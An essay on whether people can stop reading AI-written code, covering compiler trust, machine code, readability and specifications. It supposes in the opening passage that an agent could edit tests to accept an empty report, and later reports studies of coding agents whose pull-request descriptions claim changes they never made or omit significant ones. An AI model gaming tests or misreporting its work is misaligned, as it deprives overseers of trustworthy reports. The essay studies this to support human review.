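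But Vendetect now reported nothing, and its tests failed. The function had been fine, and the engineer knew it could never call itself more than a few times. The actual cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization. Macs treat such names as identical by default. Claude's explanation had nearly persuaded an expert reader, but running the program exposed the mistake. If Claude had also changed the tests to accept an empty report, they would have passed, and someone would have had to notice that the report was empty.

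### Compiler bugs and Thompson's back door

Compilers also have bugs. In 2011 Yang and colleagues described Csmith, which writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, and if the compiled versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning. In CompCert, they found such errors only in parts that its correctness proof did not cover.

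These bugs have not sent programmers back to reading machine code, because the average program rarely encounters one. Agents make mistakes much more often, and nobody would use a compiler that went wrong as often as the agents Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed. People's changes also needed repair, though less often, so human programmers would fall short of this standard too.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a more troubling problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He showed how to hide a back door that nobody could find by reading source code:

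1. He changed a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this trick, so he added another. Whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both tricks into the new version.
3. He compiled this altered compiler and then removed both tricks from its source code.

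The source code of the login program and the compiler was now clean. But the installed compiler still added the back door, and it passed both tricks on to every compiler built with it. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Programs beneath the compiler, down to the code inside the processor, could hide similar tricks.

Reading source code has therefore never removed the need to trust other tools. But the best-known defence against Thompson's attack requires source code, which weakens the argument that people can stop reading it and treat an agent as just one more tool to trust. In David A. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, an unrelated compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source, and the result then compiles the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler and everything is deterministic, the final output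 should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to pass this check. Nobody can run a similar check on a program that an agent wrote from a prompt, because a second agent would write a different program even if neither inserted malicious code.

### An AI model as a compiler

A language model that starts from source code has the same kind of input as a compiler. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate programs written in Triton, a language for graphics processors, into PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's chips. The model did this directly, whereas a compiler normally goes through several steps, each of which specialists have to build and maintain.

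A translation counts as correct here if it gives the same output as the original program for every permitted input, apart from small rounding differences. The model proposes PTX code, and a separate system runs it on random inputs chosen to provoke numerical errors. Only code that passes these checks and improves the measured speed can be used as a starting point for the next round. The model's final programs ran at between 0.83 and 3.34 times the speed of the Triton compiler's. This ability is recent. On matrix multiplication, a common task, GPT-5.4's code ran at only 0.73 times the speed of the compiler's, while GPT-6 Astra's code matched it.

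Each translation gets its own check, as in translation validation, so it doesn't matter that the model might produce different code next time. The checks are the weak point. Random tests cover only some of the permitted inputs. The program Volta can prove that PTX code does the right calculation, but it did not originally cover the instructions introduced with NVIDIA's two newest chip designs. The model also used more than 100 kinds of instruction that never appeared in the Triton compiler's output. When Costa and colleagues restricted the model to instructions that Volta could handle, the speed advantage disappeared. They extended Volta to the newer chips, but the proof that Volta itself is sound is unfinished.

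So AI can do a compiler's job if the input has an exact meaning, as Triton code does, and something reliable checks the output. Because the owner's sentence about vouchers has no exact meaning, no checker could show that either of the two agents was right.

### Machine code without source code

In February 2026 Elon Musk went further and predicted that people would soon not bother with coding. "The AI just creates the binary directly," he told staff at his company xAI, adding that this might happen "maybe even by the end of this year", according to Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026). He also claimed that AI could make more efficient binaries than any compiler could.

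As of early December, agents in ordinary software development still write source code, and compilers still translate it. But models can now work on machine code directly, at least on a small scale. On llmtobinary's website *an AI writes the machine code*, an AI writes programs, including a platform game, byte by byte for a simulated chip designed for AI to program.

In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested six models on real machine code. Each model received a tiny program of about 1,500 bytes as a string of ones and zeros, along with a request such as changing "smaller than" to "greater than". It had to answer in one go, without tools, by naming the bits to replace. Hidden tests then ran the edited program.

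Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 491 of 500 attempts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 48% from the bits alone, but in 98% when the prompt also included a disassembler's listing, which shows machine code as readable instructions. The other four models succeeded in at most 38% even with the listing. Every model except Claude succeeded much more often at changing data, such as the text "door shut", than at changing instructions.

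Claude failed in 11 of its 1,000 attempts with and without the listing, and in ten of them its output differed from the compiler's by one bit. One wrong bit can matter a great deal. On the processor in the test, a single bit determines whether a comparison allows for negative numbers. If that bit is wrong, a program that checks whether a number is above 20 works for 5 and for 50, but it treats minus 5 as a huge positive number and returns yes. A reader might notice the wrong kind of comparison in source code, but in the binary the error is one digit among about 12,000.

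The experiment is still a long way from Musk's prediction. The models edited existing programs instead of writing new ones, and each program was compiled from 10 to 15 lines of C plus a small support file. Chacón Sartori also needed source code to judge the results, because the expected answers came from compiling a correct C version of each change.

The *Category Error* essay argues that having AI write binaries directly makes no economic sense, even if it can. It quotes Glauber Costa, who founded the database company Turso. He points out that compiling uses only processor time, which is cheaper than running a language model, and that an AI better than today's compilers could just write and use a better compiler. One of Chacón Sartori's examples supports his point about cost. To change one byte of a program, DeepSeek produced 49,516 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes)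 when it had only the bits, and 3,730 when it had the disassembler's listing. The essay also asserts that a language model cannot produce correct binaries, but Claude's results show that this no longer holds for very small programs.

The speed gains in *AI as a Compiler* are a better argument for Musk's side, since some programs run so often that a faster version is easily worth the effort of producing it. But even there, the readable Triton program still defines what the fast version has to compute, and engineers can go back to it when they want to change the calculation or move it to a different chip.

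### What readable code makes possible

Source code also has uses that don't depend on anyone reading all of it. Git and similar tools record which lines changed, when and on whose behalf. If customers complain about voucher prices on Tuesday, the owner's engineer can look at Monday's changes and may find that three lines swapped places. Debuggers can point to the line where a program failed. The same source can be compiled for different kinds of processor, while a binary for an Intel chip will not run on the ARM chip in most phones.

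Specialists already compare binaries and search them for faults, and companies do this with products whose source code they can't see. *Why "Skip the Code, Ship the Binary" Is a Category Error* therefore overstates the problem when it claims that without source code, people could not compare versions, and that review and security audits would become impossible. But a small change in the source can shift addresses throughout the binary, so a three-line edit might show up as many scattered differences.

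Readable code also allows someone to check an agent's work without relying on the agent. If the agent tells the owner that her program applies the voucher after the discount, an engineer can verify that by reading the three lines. The engineer does not have to verify every answer. If one in ten of the agent's answers were wrong, 20 random checks would reveal at least one error about 88% of the time. Each check takes minutes in source code. In machine code it could take an expert hours, so a small team would probably do very few.

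### Whether AI code will become unreadable

Agents might also keep writing source code that gradually becomes impossible to follow. In the MIT CSAIL essay *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), the computer scientist Nir Shavit predicts and welcomes this. Models write readable code today because they learned from human code. Programs for chess and Go also started by imitating people, but after playing millions of games against themselves, they made moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects code to become similarly hard to explain once models learn to optimize it rather than imitate human code. People would then test and observe programs as "algorithmic objects", much as scientists study nature.

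He thinks people would lose less than they fear. An employer already gives a programmer a task, trusts her to do it and test it, and asks her to fix whatever breaks. Unlike a programmer who has left the company, the AI that wrote a program can always come back to analyse or change it, so comments and clear structure for human maintainers would be wasted effort. This comparison with an employee is more convincing than the one with a compiler, because it doesn't require agents to preserve an exact meaning. But an employer can usually ask another programmer to review an employee's work, and unreadable code would prevent that.

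Programming also differs from chess in how success is judged. The rules of chess determine who won, so a program can learn from millions of games without knowing what people think of its moves. No such rule determines whether code should apply the discount or the voucher first. A model trained only to write code that passes tests and runs fast will get better at those things, whether or not the code does what the owner meant.

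So far, AI-written code is about as readable as human-written code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared Python functions that people wrote before 2022 with five recent models' solutions to the same 2,735 tasks. A program scored each function's readability from features such as names, comments, line lengths and layout. The AI version scored higher in 57% of comparisons on tasks from open-source projects and in 51% on programming puzzles. The overall difference was statistically significant but small.

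Human code more often mixed styles or lacked comments. AI code was tidily formatted but tended to be too complex, to repeat in comments what the code already made clear, and to call unknown functions from other software. The AI code's faults look more like the opposite of the terse shortcuts Shavit predicts, which work well but read terribly. They are consistent with the needless error checks that ezyang had to remove from AI-written code on PyTorch.

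The study does not refute his prediction, which concerns future models trained differently. It compares models at one point in time, so it cannot show a trend. Its functions were at most 100 lines long, excluding comments and blank lines, and a program can be confusing even if each of its functions is clear. The scores are also rough, since the scoring program matched human experts' judgments on about 74% of a set of labelled examples. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, found that such programs' ratings often differ from people's. They describe a short function that works out the day of the week using a table of numbers hidden inside a piece of text. Five developers all gave it the lowest possible rating, but four established scoring programs ranked it as more readable than at least 74% of the samples.

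The PTX experiment provides some evidence for Shavit's mechanism. It selected among correct programs by speed, and the model used instructions that the ordinary compiler never used. Where people reward only speed, code may well move away from familiar patterns. Most business software has little to gain from such optimizations, because it spends much of its time waiting for databases and customers.

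### Conventions and languages for agents

Readable code may also help agents. Ye and colleagues cite research in which language models, like people, struggled with hard-to-read code. Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, tested whether a model costs less to run when its text drops human conventions. He wrote a program's log of 200 events from an imaginary online shop in several formats. One format used plain sentences such as "Payment failed for order #4521: insufficient funds", and the compressed format reduced that to a string of codes. A Claude model answered the same five questions about each version.

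| Log format | Tokens in the log | Tokens in the whole session | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sentences | 8,072 | 18,900 | 1 min 36 s |
| Structured fields with full names | 7,106 | 24,000 | 5 min 24 s |
| Compressed codes | 6,695 | 31,600 | 7 min 0 s |
| Compressed codes with a decoding tool | 6,695 | 28,300 | 4 min 5 s |

Compression made the log 17% shorter but the session 67% more expensive, because the model used many more tokens working out what the codes meant. The model answered all the questions correctly in every format. The test used one model and one session per format, so some of the difference may be chance. Looking up facts in a log also differs from changing a program.

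Ustynov concludes that agents need clear names at least as much as people do, but he suggests giving them fewer and larger files, longer notes on why each change was made, and a map of the program to read at the start of a session. People divide programs into many small files because they can't keep much in mind at once, but an agent has to use tokens to open each file. In one typical Java design, a feature with about 18 lines of business rules takes up around 170 lines across at least eight files. An agent could do without most of the other lines, and perhaps a human reader could too. He has not tested these proposals on code, and he acknowledges that code arranged for agents could be harder for people to review.

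Others have begun to design programming languages for AI. Ustynov describes one called Quasar, in which models write instructions that a computer can carry out in parallel, cutting running time by 42–56%. Some proposed languages keep ordinary English words, because `function` can take fewer tokens than `fn`. Models would also be less practiced in a new language, since they have seen millions of programs in existing languages and none in the new one. So for now, much of what helps agents also helps human readers, especially in the choice of names.

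### Code nobody reads and code nobody could read

A team that stops reading its source code can start reading it again after a complaint, before selling the company, or when it no longer trusts its agent. This is possible only if the code stays reviewable, meaning that a competent person could work out what it does and why with a bearable amount of effort. Programmers have long joked about "write-only code", which is so cryptic that even its author cannot read it later. Code that nobody reads is write-only in practice, even if it is reviewable.

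AI is lowering that cost for binaries. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a set of challenges in working out what binaries do. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of them on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Few binaries are therefore impossible to understand. But a person who learns what a binary does from an AI model still has to trust the model's account or pay an expert to check it. The binary also usually lacks the comments that might have explained why the voucher comes last.

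A program written in a readable language can still be too complex to review. If agents add a little unnecessary complexity with every change, a million lines of source code might become too tangled for anyone to understand, even though each line looks ordinary. A team that doesn't read the code would not notice this, but it could check by asking an engineer every few months to explain a randomly chosen part of the program without the agent's help, and recording how long that takes.

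## Specifications and other texts people can read instead

People who don't read a program's source code can read other texts about it. The shop owner could read the sentence she gave the agent, the agent's plan, a page of refund rules, a list of worked examples, or the agent's own account of what it built. These are all intermediate representations, forms between a person's intention and the running program. Source code is one too, but most of the others are easier to read. How much control the owner gets from reading one depends on whether she understands it and how it relates to the code.

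### The intent gap

The owner meant to give customers a month with the item, but her program gave them a month from the order. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) of Microsoft Research calls the difference between what a person means and what a program does the intent gap. Programmers have always had to deal with it, but Lahiri thinks AI makes it worse by producing more plausible-looking code than people can examine.

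When a text sits between the owner's intention and the program, there are two things to check: whether the text matches her intention, and whether the program follows the text. Suppose she reads and approves a rule that starts a 30-day period on delivery. She now knows that the rule matches her intention, but not whether the program follows it. If she had misread the rule, the program could follow it exactly and still do the wrong thing.

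### From prompts to formal languages

The refund rule could be written in at least seven forms. The owner's original sentence is a prompt. A plan lists the steps the agent intends to take, such as finding the payment file and adding a date check. Because it mostly describes the work, it could easily leave out when the 30 days begin. A structured specification breaks the request into separate requirements, such as "If the customer asks no more than 30 days after delivery, refund the full price." Pseudocode is laid out like a program but uses ordinary words in place of exact commands.

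An input-output example gives one situation and the right result. For instance, a customer orders a coat on 1 March, receives it on 10 March, asks for a refund on 5 April and gets the refund. The request comes 35 days after the order but only 26 days after the delivery, so the owner's program fails this example.

A contract states a condition that must hold whenever the program runs, for instance that it refuses a refund only if more than 30 days have passed since delivery. Programmers call a condition on the result of a piece of code a postcondition. A domain-specific language is a small formal language for one kind of task. In a language for shop rules, the owner might write `refund full_price until 30 days after delivery`, using words the language's designers have already defined.

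| Text | Who usually writes it | What it leaves open | How the code relates to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The person who wants the program | Everything the person doesn't mention | An agent generates code from it |
| Plan | The agent, often with a person's approval | Most of the program's behavior | An agent generates code from it |
| Structured specification | A person, an agent or both | Cases it omits and words with several meanings | An agent generates code from it, and people or AI may check the code against it |
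| Pseudocode | A programmer or an agent | The exact meaning of its informal steps | An agent generates code from it, or it describes existing code |
| Input-output examples | A person, or an agent with a person's approval | Every case that is not on the list | Tests check the code against them |
| Contract | A programmer or an agent | Every property it doesn't mention | Automatic checks or a proof compare the code with it |
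| Domain-specific language | A specialist or an agent | Little within its domain | A compiler generates code from it, or a checker compares the code with it |

An AI can work better from ordinary language than from a more formal text. Grynets, Piznak and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Code—Text—Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution*, had models rewrite old programs by first converting them into an intermediate text. In their experiments, ordinary language worked better than pseudocode, graphs or a notation like the ones compilers use internally.

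### Which texts give control

If an agent generates code from a text, the owner can change the program by changing the text, though how reliably this works depends on the agent. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, asked three models to build interactive charts for business questions, such as what happens to profit if marketing spending rises 15% in the US and falls 10% in Europe. Depending on the model, 17% to 45% of attempts produced nothing that worked. Of the charts that worked, up to 77.5% omitted or misstated what the question was trying to find out, and up to 58.2% got its constraints wrong. These faulty charts responded to clicks and looked plausible, so a user would have had to read the code to notice the errors.

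Checking code against a text gives people a different kind of control. If a test, a proof or a careful reader shows that the code breaks the text's rules, people can stop it before it goes into use, even if the agent never saw the text.

Editing a text that only describes the code doesn't change the program. If the owner corrects "order" to "delivery" in such a description, customers still lose their refunds. A mistake in the description doesn't affect the program either, so running the program won't reveal it. The owner may still learn something useful from an accurate description and give the agent a new instruction, but she can't tell whether the description is accurate unless someone compares it with the code.

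A specification used to write code can become outdated as the code changes. In spec-driven development, a fast-growing practice, people and agents write a specification before the agent writes the code. The guide *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) distinguishes three levels of rigor. In "spec-first" work, the specification guides the initial development. In "spec-anchored" work, the team also keeps it in line with the code afterwards. In "spec-as-source" work, people edit only the specification and regenerate the code from it.

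For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub projects, nearly all of them from 2025 or later, and interviewed 21 practitioners. The practitioners agreed that a specification should record intent, but many also included details of how the code should work. These details may help the agent, but they go out of date as the code changes. Practitioners described comparing the specification with the code mainly when they finished a change, and much less as an ongoing check. If an engineer later corrects the refund rule only in the code, anyone who reads the specification will learn the old rule. In *Learnings from a No-Code Library*, Breunig (2026) describes spec-driven development as a feedback loop and presents a prototype tool for keeping the specification, tests and code in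 step.

The practitioners also said that agents behaved more reliably with specifications, but that working this way required more planning and reviewing. They used specifications mostly for new features.

Programmers can also control code by editing a description of it. *NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which an AI model summarizes existing code in ordinary language. When the programmer asks for a change, the tool first shows how the summary would change, and it edits the code only after the programmer has corrected and approved the new wording. Twenty developers who tried it reported more confidence and a greater sense of control. However, people can feel in control when they are not, and the tool relies on the same AI model for both the summary and the code.

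### Summaries by the agent that wrote the code

Instead of code, people are most likely to read the agent's own summary. The summary is weak evidence about the code because the same misunderstanding can affect both. For example, an agent that takes "within 30 days" to mean 30 days from the order may write the wrong code and then honestly report that customers can get refunds within 30 days.

An agent's report that its code is right is evidence only to the extent that the agent would be less likely to make it if the code were wrong. For illustration, suppose the owner is 80% sure of the program (odds of 4 to 1), and the agent reports success for 98% of its correct programs and 90% of its incorrect ones. The report multiplies her odds by 98/90, which raises her confidence only to about 81%, because the agent reports success almost as often when the program is wrong. A test that passes 98% of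 correct programs but only 20% of incorrect ones would multiply her original odds by 98/20 and raise her confidence to about 95%.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used a program to compare agents' descriptions of 23,247 pull requests with the actual changes. The program found a clear mismatch in 1.7% of them. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin, two of the five agents studied. In a sample that people also judged, the program missed about 45% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of those it reported were false alarms.

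Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22.0% it left out significant ones. Some of the claimed changes may have come from unfinished work, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and labels such as "WIP" (work in progress). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports that agents' descriptions generally fit their code.

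Most summaries are therefore roughly accurate, at least by these measures. But Gong and colleagues' program checked only whether the description was long enough for the change, mentioned the right kinds of file and used wording that suited the type of task. "Adds a 30-day limit on refunds" could score well, and would be true, whether the code counted from the order or the delivery. The owner wouldn't learn from it which date the code used.

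Grynets and colleagues distinguish a summary, which may leave out details, from a specification that is full enough for someone to rebuild the code from it. This suggests testing a description by having another agent write the program from it alone, then checking whether the new program behaves like the original. If one program counts from the order date and the other from the delivery date, the description didn't specify which date to use.

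### Two ways to remove duplicates

Lahiri illustrates the intent gap with a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person might want a single copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another might want to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A typical model's answer follows the first reading:

```
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
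    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

Nothing in this code is faulty, so a test for crashes or a search for common bugs would turn up nothing. It is wrong only for a user who wanted [1, 3, 4]. That user could express her intention in a postcondition with two parts. Written as loops, Lahiri's version comes to this:

```
for x in result:
    assert numbers.count(x) == 1
for x in numbers:
    if numbers.count(x) == 1:
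        assert x in result
```

The first loop requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. The second requires every number that occurs exactly once in the original list to be in the result. `assert` stops the program if the condition is false. Several possible results for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] show what each part does:

| Result | Passes the first loop | Passes the second loop | Accepted |
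| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [1, 3, 4] | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | No, 2 occurs twice in the original | Yes | No |
| [1, 3] | Yes | No, 4 is missing | No |
| [] | Yes | No, 1, 3 and 4 are missing | No |
| [4, 3, 1] | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So the postcondition distinguishes the two readings for every list, whereas a single example covers only one list. But it also accepts [4, 3, 1], which may be a mistake if the order matters, and [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a new duplicate. To rule these out, a user would have to add conditions.

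### Sound and complete specifications

A specification can be too strict or too lenient. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, treat a person's intent as a set of programs. Call the set of programs she would accept U, and the set that satisfies the specification S. In Lahiri's terms:

- the specification is sound if U ⊆ S, so that it rejects no program she would accept;
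- it is complete if S ⊆ U, so that it rejects every program she would not accept.

If a specification is both sound and complete, the programs it allows are exactly the ones the owner would accept. A rule that refunds must arrive within one second might be unsound, because the owner would accept refunds that take a day. A rule that only forbids refunds larger than the price is incomplete, because a program that never pays any refunds satisfies it.

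No computer can work out which programs belong to U, because the owner's intention exists only in her head, and she may not have considered every case. Councilman and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a new file in a certain place without saying what it should contain or who should own it.

Lahiri therefore measures both properties against a set of tests, each with an input and a correct output. A specification is sound for these tests if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, a program changes the correct outputs into wrong ones and calculates the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. If [1, 3, 4] is correct and the other five results in the table are wrong, the postcondition for removing duplicates rejects three out of five, or 60%. If the user doesn't care about the order, [4, 3, 1] is not a mistake, and the score becomes three out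 of four. The scores depend on the tests, which someone still has to get right, and on whether the changed outputs resemble mistakes that agents make.

This method exposed a fault in a specification that experts had rated "strong". The model GPT-4 had written it for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required that

- every item in the result be in both lists;
- no item appear twice in the result.

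For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3], which meets both conditions. An empty list also meets them, because it has no items that could be missing from an input or appear twice. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore satisfy the specification, and a computer could prove that it did.

The first condition requires only that every item in the result be in both lists. The corrected version also requires every item that is in both lists to be in the result, which rules out the empty answer here. In the formal notation, `<==>` replaces `==>`. The same evaluation found three specifications that people had labeled wrongly and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

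The reviewers' mistake is not unusual. In the experiment in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), 62 people judged whether formal rules would keep an agent safe in a simulated game of capture the flag and let it finish its task. They tended to approve the rules, so they judged valid ones more accurately than invalid ones. People who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident. Most engineers at Bosch also found formal notation hard to understand, according to *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023). If the owner approves a precise rule that she can't read properly, it won't help her that the program matches the rule perfectly.

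Councilman and colleagues try to make formal rules easier to approve. Their system, Astrogator, uses a formal language that resembles English. The user confirms that a statement in this language matches her request, and the system then checks the AI's code against the statement. On 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs and recognized 92% of the incorrect ones. Astrogator works only for Ansible, a language for setting up computers and installing software on them. Councilman and colleagues doubt that their checking method would work for every language.

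### Tests at points of ambiguity

A person who can't read formal rules can often still judge an example. In a system called TiCoder, a model writes several candidate programs and possible tests from one prompt. The system runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the most informative test. She says whether its expected result is right, and the system discards the candidates that conflict with her answer. The process can repeat.

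The best test splits the candidates evenly. If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the test the score

min(p, f) / max(p, f),

or zero if every candidate crashes. Suppose five candidates for the shop apply the 10% discount before the $10 voucher and five deduct the voucher first. A test with a $200 order and no voucher scores 0, because all ten charge $180. A test that expects a $105 order with a voucher to cost $84.50 scores 5/5 = 1. Whether the owner accepts or rejects it, five candidates go, and she has settled the order of the two steps without reading any code.

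Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers. Each programmer had three short Python tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and up to 15 minutes for each. For every task, the researchers had prepared five programs, one correct and four with faults that GPT-3.5 had made. The programmer had to say which program was correct, if any.

Each programmer used three assistants, a different one for each task. One only displayed the five programs. Another first showed two tests, asked the programmer to accept or reject each, and removed any programs that didn't match the answers. The third showed only the tests' inputs and asked the programmer to supply the right outputs. The researchers varied the order and which assistant went with which task.

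| | Programs only | Accept or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and the reductions in mental load were statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not.

People seem to recognize a right answer more easily than they produce one. In one task, the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6] was 0, because counting was meant to start at 0. Everyone accepted a test that gave this answer, but when people had to supply the answer themselves, half said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some might also have accepted a test that gave 3. In another task, though, everyone rejected the two tests that had wrong answers.

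A mistake at this stage makes the system remove every correct program, so a user who is unsure needs to be able to skip the question.

The study was small, with about 15 attempts per assistant, and its tasks were exercises for beginners. The researchers also made sure that the tests would eliminate at least one wrong program. Nine of the 15 participants came from academia and six from industry, although Lahiri describes them as professional developers. Perhaps most importantly, the participants received a description of what the program should do, and the researchers answered questions about it, whereas the shop owner has to work out what she wants by herself.

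TiCoder also depends on differences among the candidates. If all ten counted the 30 days from the order, no test could separate them on that point, and the user would never get a question about delivery. Lahiri acknowledges that generating enough varied candidates also takes a lot of computation for large programs.

### Dijkstra's objection

In the late 1970s the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that people should not want to program in ordinary language. He disagreed with supporters who thought people would have less to do if machines took over more of the work of understanding. The total amount of work isn't fixed, he wrote, because people and machines also have to communicate, and a poor means of communication can make more work for both.

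Dijkstra regarded formal notation as a privilege, because a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and these exclude many kinds of nonsense that are hard to avoid in ordinary language. He thought people found their native languages natural because they could easily use them to make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". In his account, Greek mathematics stalled because it relied on words and pictures, and modern mathematics advanced quickly once people such as Descartes and Leibniz had designed symbols for it. He guessed that if computers had understood only ordinary language from the start, computer scientists would have spent their time working their way back to a formal system.

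Dijkstra suspected that machines programmable in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. People have now built them, and they are much easier for the owner to use than he expected, because she can get a working shop without learning any notation. But his point about hidden nonsense still applies, since the owner's sentence about discounts and vouchers sounded clear but had two meanings. Dijkstra valued programming languages partly because they turned many careless mistakes into error messages, whereas an agent is more likely to pick one of the meanings and continue.

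### Whether a complete specification is as long as the code

People could respond to Dijkstra by writing longer and more careful specifications. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a specification precise enough for an agent to follow reliably ends up very close to code. She examines Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published it with a specification and suggested that users have an agent build their own version from that specification. The specification is already a sixth as long as the code published with it, and it contains lists of database fields, formulas for how long to wait before retrying, and whole algorithms in pseudocode.

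Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from this specification in Haskell. The result had several bugs. After she got Claude to fix them, the program still made no progress on a sample task of creating an empty repository. She adds that most programs that read YAML, a common format for settings, don't fully follow its specification, even though it is extremely detailed and comes with tests. In her view, people wrote specifications to make themselves think, never to save time, and they won't think carefully if their aim is to deliver faster.

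We can't infer how often agents fail from one failed attempt in one language, and agents have improved since March. The ratio of one to six is also inconclusive, since this specification apparently wasn't detailed enough.

Whether a complete specification is as long as the code seems to depend on what the code does. A specification of sorting needs only two conditions: the result contains the same items as the input, and no item is smaller than the one before it. Python's sorting routine takes hundreds of lines, nearly all of them to make it fast. The refund rule, by contrast, has two lines of code, and almost every word in them determines something the owner cares about, so a complete specification can hardly be shorter. Lahiri's postcondition for removing duplicates is longer than the single line that removes them in the model's program. Much business software resembles the refund rule,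 so there is good reason to doubt that its owners can describe all of it in a page or two.

### Specifying only what matters

A specification can be sound even if the owner deliberately leaves some things out. She might require that no refund exceed the price paid, that nobody pay twice for one order, and that every customer have 30 days from delivery, but leave the layout of the files and the wording of the receipts to the agent. Four or five such rules are short enough for her to read every time they change, and a computer can check the code against them.

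Lahiri recommends spending effort in proportion to the risk, from a few tests at points of ambiguity up to a full formal specification. Models can help by proposing rules. In one experiment he cites, postconditions written by models caught one in eight real bugs from a collection of large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. These rules took little effort to produce, so they are useful even though they missed most of the bugs. Lahiri also thinks one well-chosen condition that must always hold for a data structure can replace hundreds of rules about individual functions.

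Domain-specific languages make complete specifications practical in some narrow fields. In a system called 3DGen, AI agents translate the written standards for network messages into a formal language, and a compiler turns the result into code that provably follows the formal description. 3DGen has done this for 20 standard formats. These standards already state in detail what each message contains, whereas most shop owners could not describe how their refunds should work in as much detail.

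A formal language also makes mistakes easier to locate. Gathani and colleagues had models translate business questions into a specification with named fields, such as the objective and the constraints, before a compiler built the charts. About 52% of the specifications were right at first, and repairs aimed at particular kinds of error raised this to 80%. A wrong constraint appeared in the constraints field, where a person or program could correct it, whereas it could have been anywhere in directly generated code. However, the researchers found the errors by comparing the specifications with intentions that people had written out beforehand.

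Any partial specification depends on someone knowing what matters. If the owner had thought of slow deliveries, she would have mentioned them in her prompt. Her three rules protect her against problems she has already imagined, and she needs other methods, such as TiCoder's questions, to find the rest.

### Plainbook

Data analysts often work in notebooks, documents made up of short steps called cells, each with its code and its result. *Plainbook* (De Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues, 2026) describes a notebook in which people read, edit and share an ordinary-language description of each step. An AI generates the code from that description, and the notebook shows the code only on request. The developers designed it this way because one of them had been the only computer scientist on a university committee that used notebooks, and the other members could see the results but couldn't follow the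 code.

Plainbook keeps the user's original statement of what the code is for, so a later reader can compare the code with what the user asked for. Notebooks usually keep the code and discard the prompt, as Google's Colab does when a user asks an AI for code. A reader can then have an AI explain the code, but de Alfaro and colleagues found that such explanations go into great detail about how the code works and lose the short original statement of its purpose.

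Plainbook also stores the code. When a user edits a description, the AI receives the old code and revises it only if it no longer matches the new description, so a small edit is less likely to cause unrelated changes. So even in Plainbook, the description doesn't fully record what the program does.

Users can check the code without reading it. They can ask an AI, preferably a different model from the one that wrote the code, whether the code fits the description. In one example, a step was supposed to count the years in which each country had played international football, and the AI reported that the code counted some years twice. Users can also run a step on a few simple rows of data and compare the result with an answer they work out by hand. Other tests compare stages of the analysis, for instance to make sure that no country has disappeared.

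De Alfaro and colleagues report that Plainbook worked well for the committee's analyses. Most steps were simple, and members with little programming experience could suggest prompts during meetings. The researchers have not compared how many errors Plainbook users miss with how many other people miss. One practical problem is that when someone edits an early step, Plainbook regenerates the code for all the later ones, which is slow and usually unnecessary.

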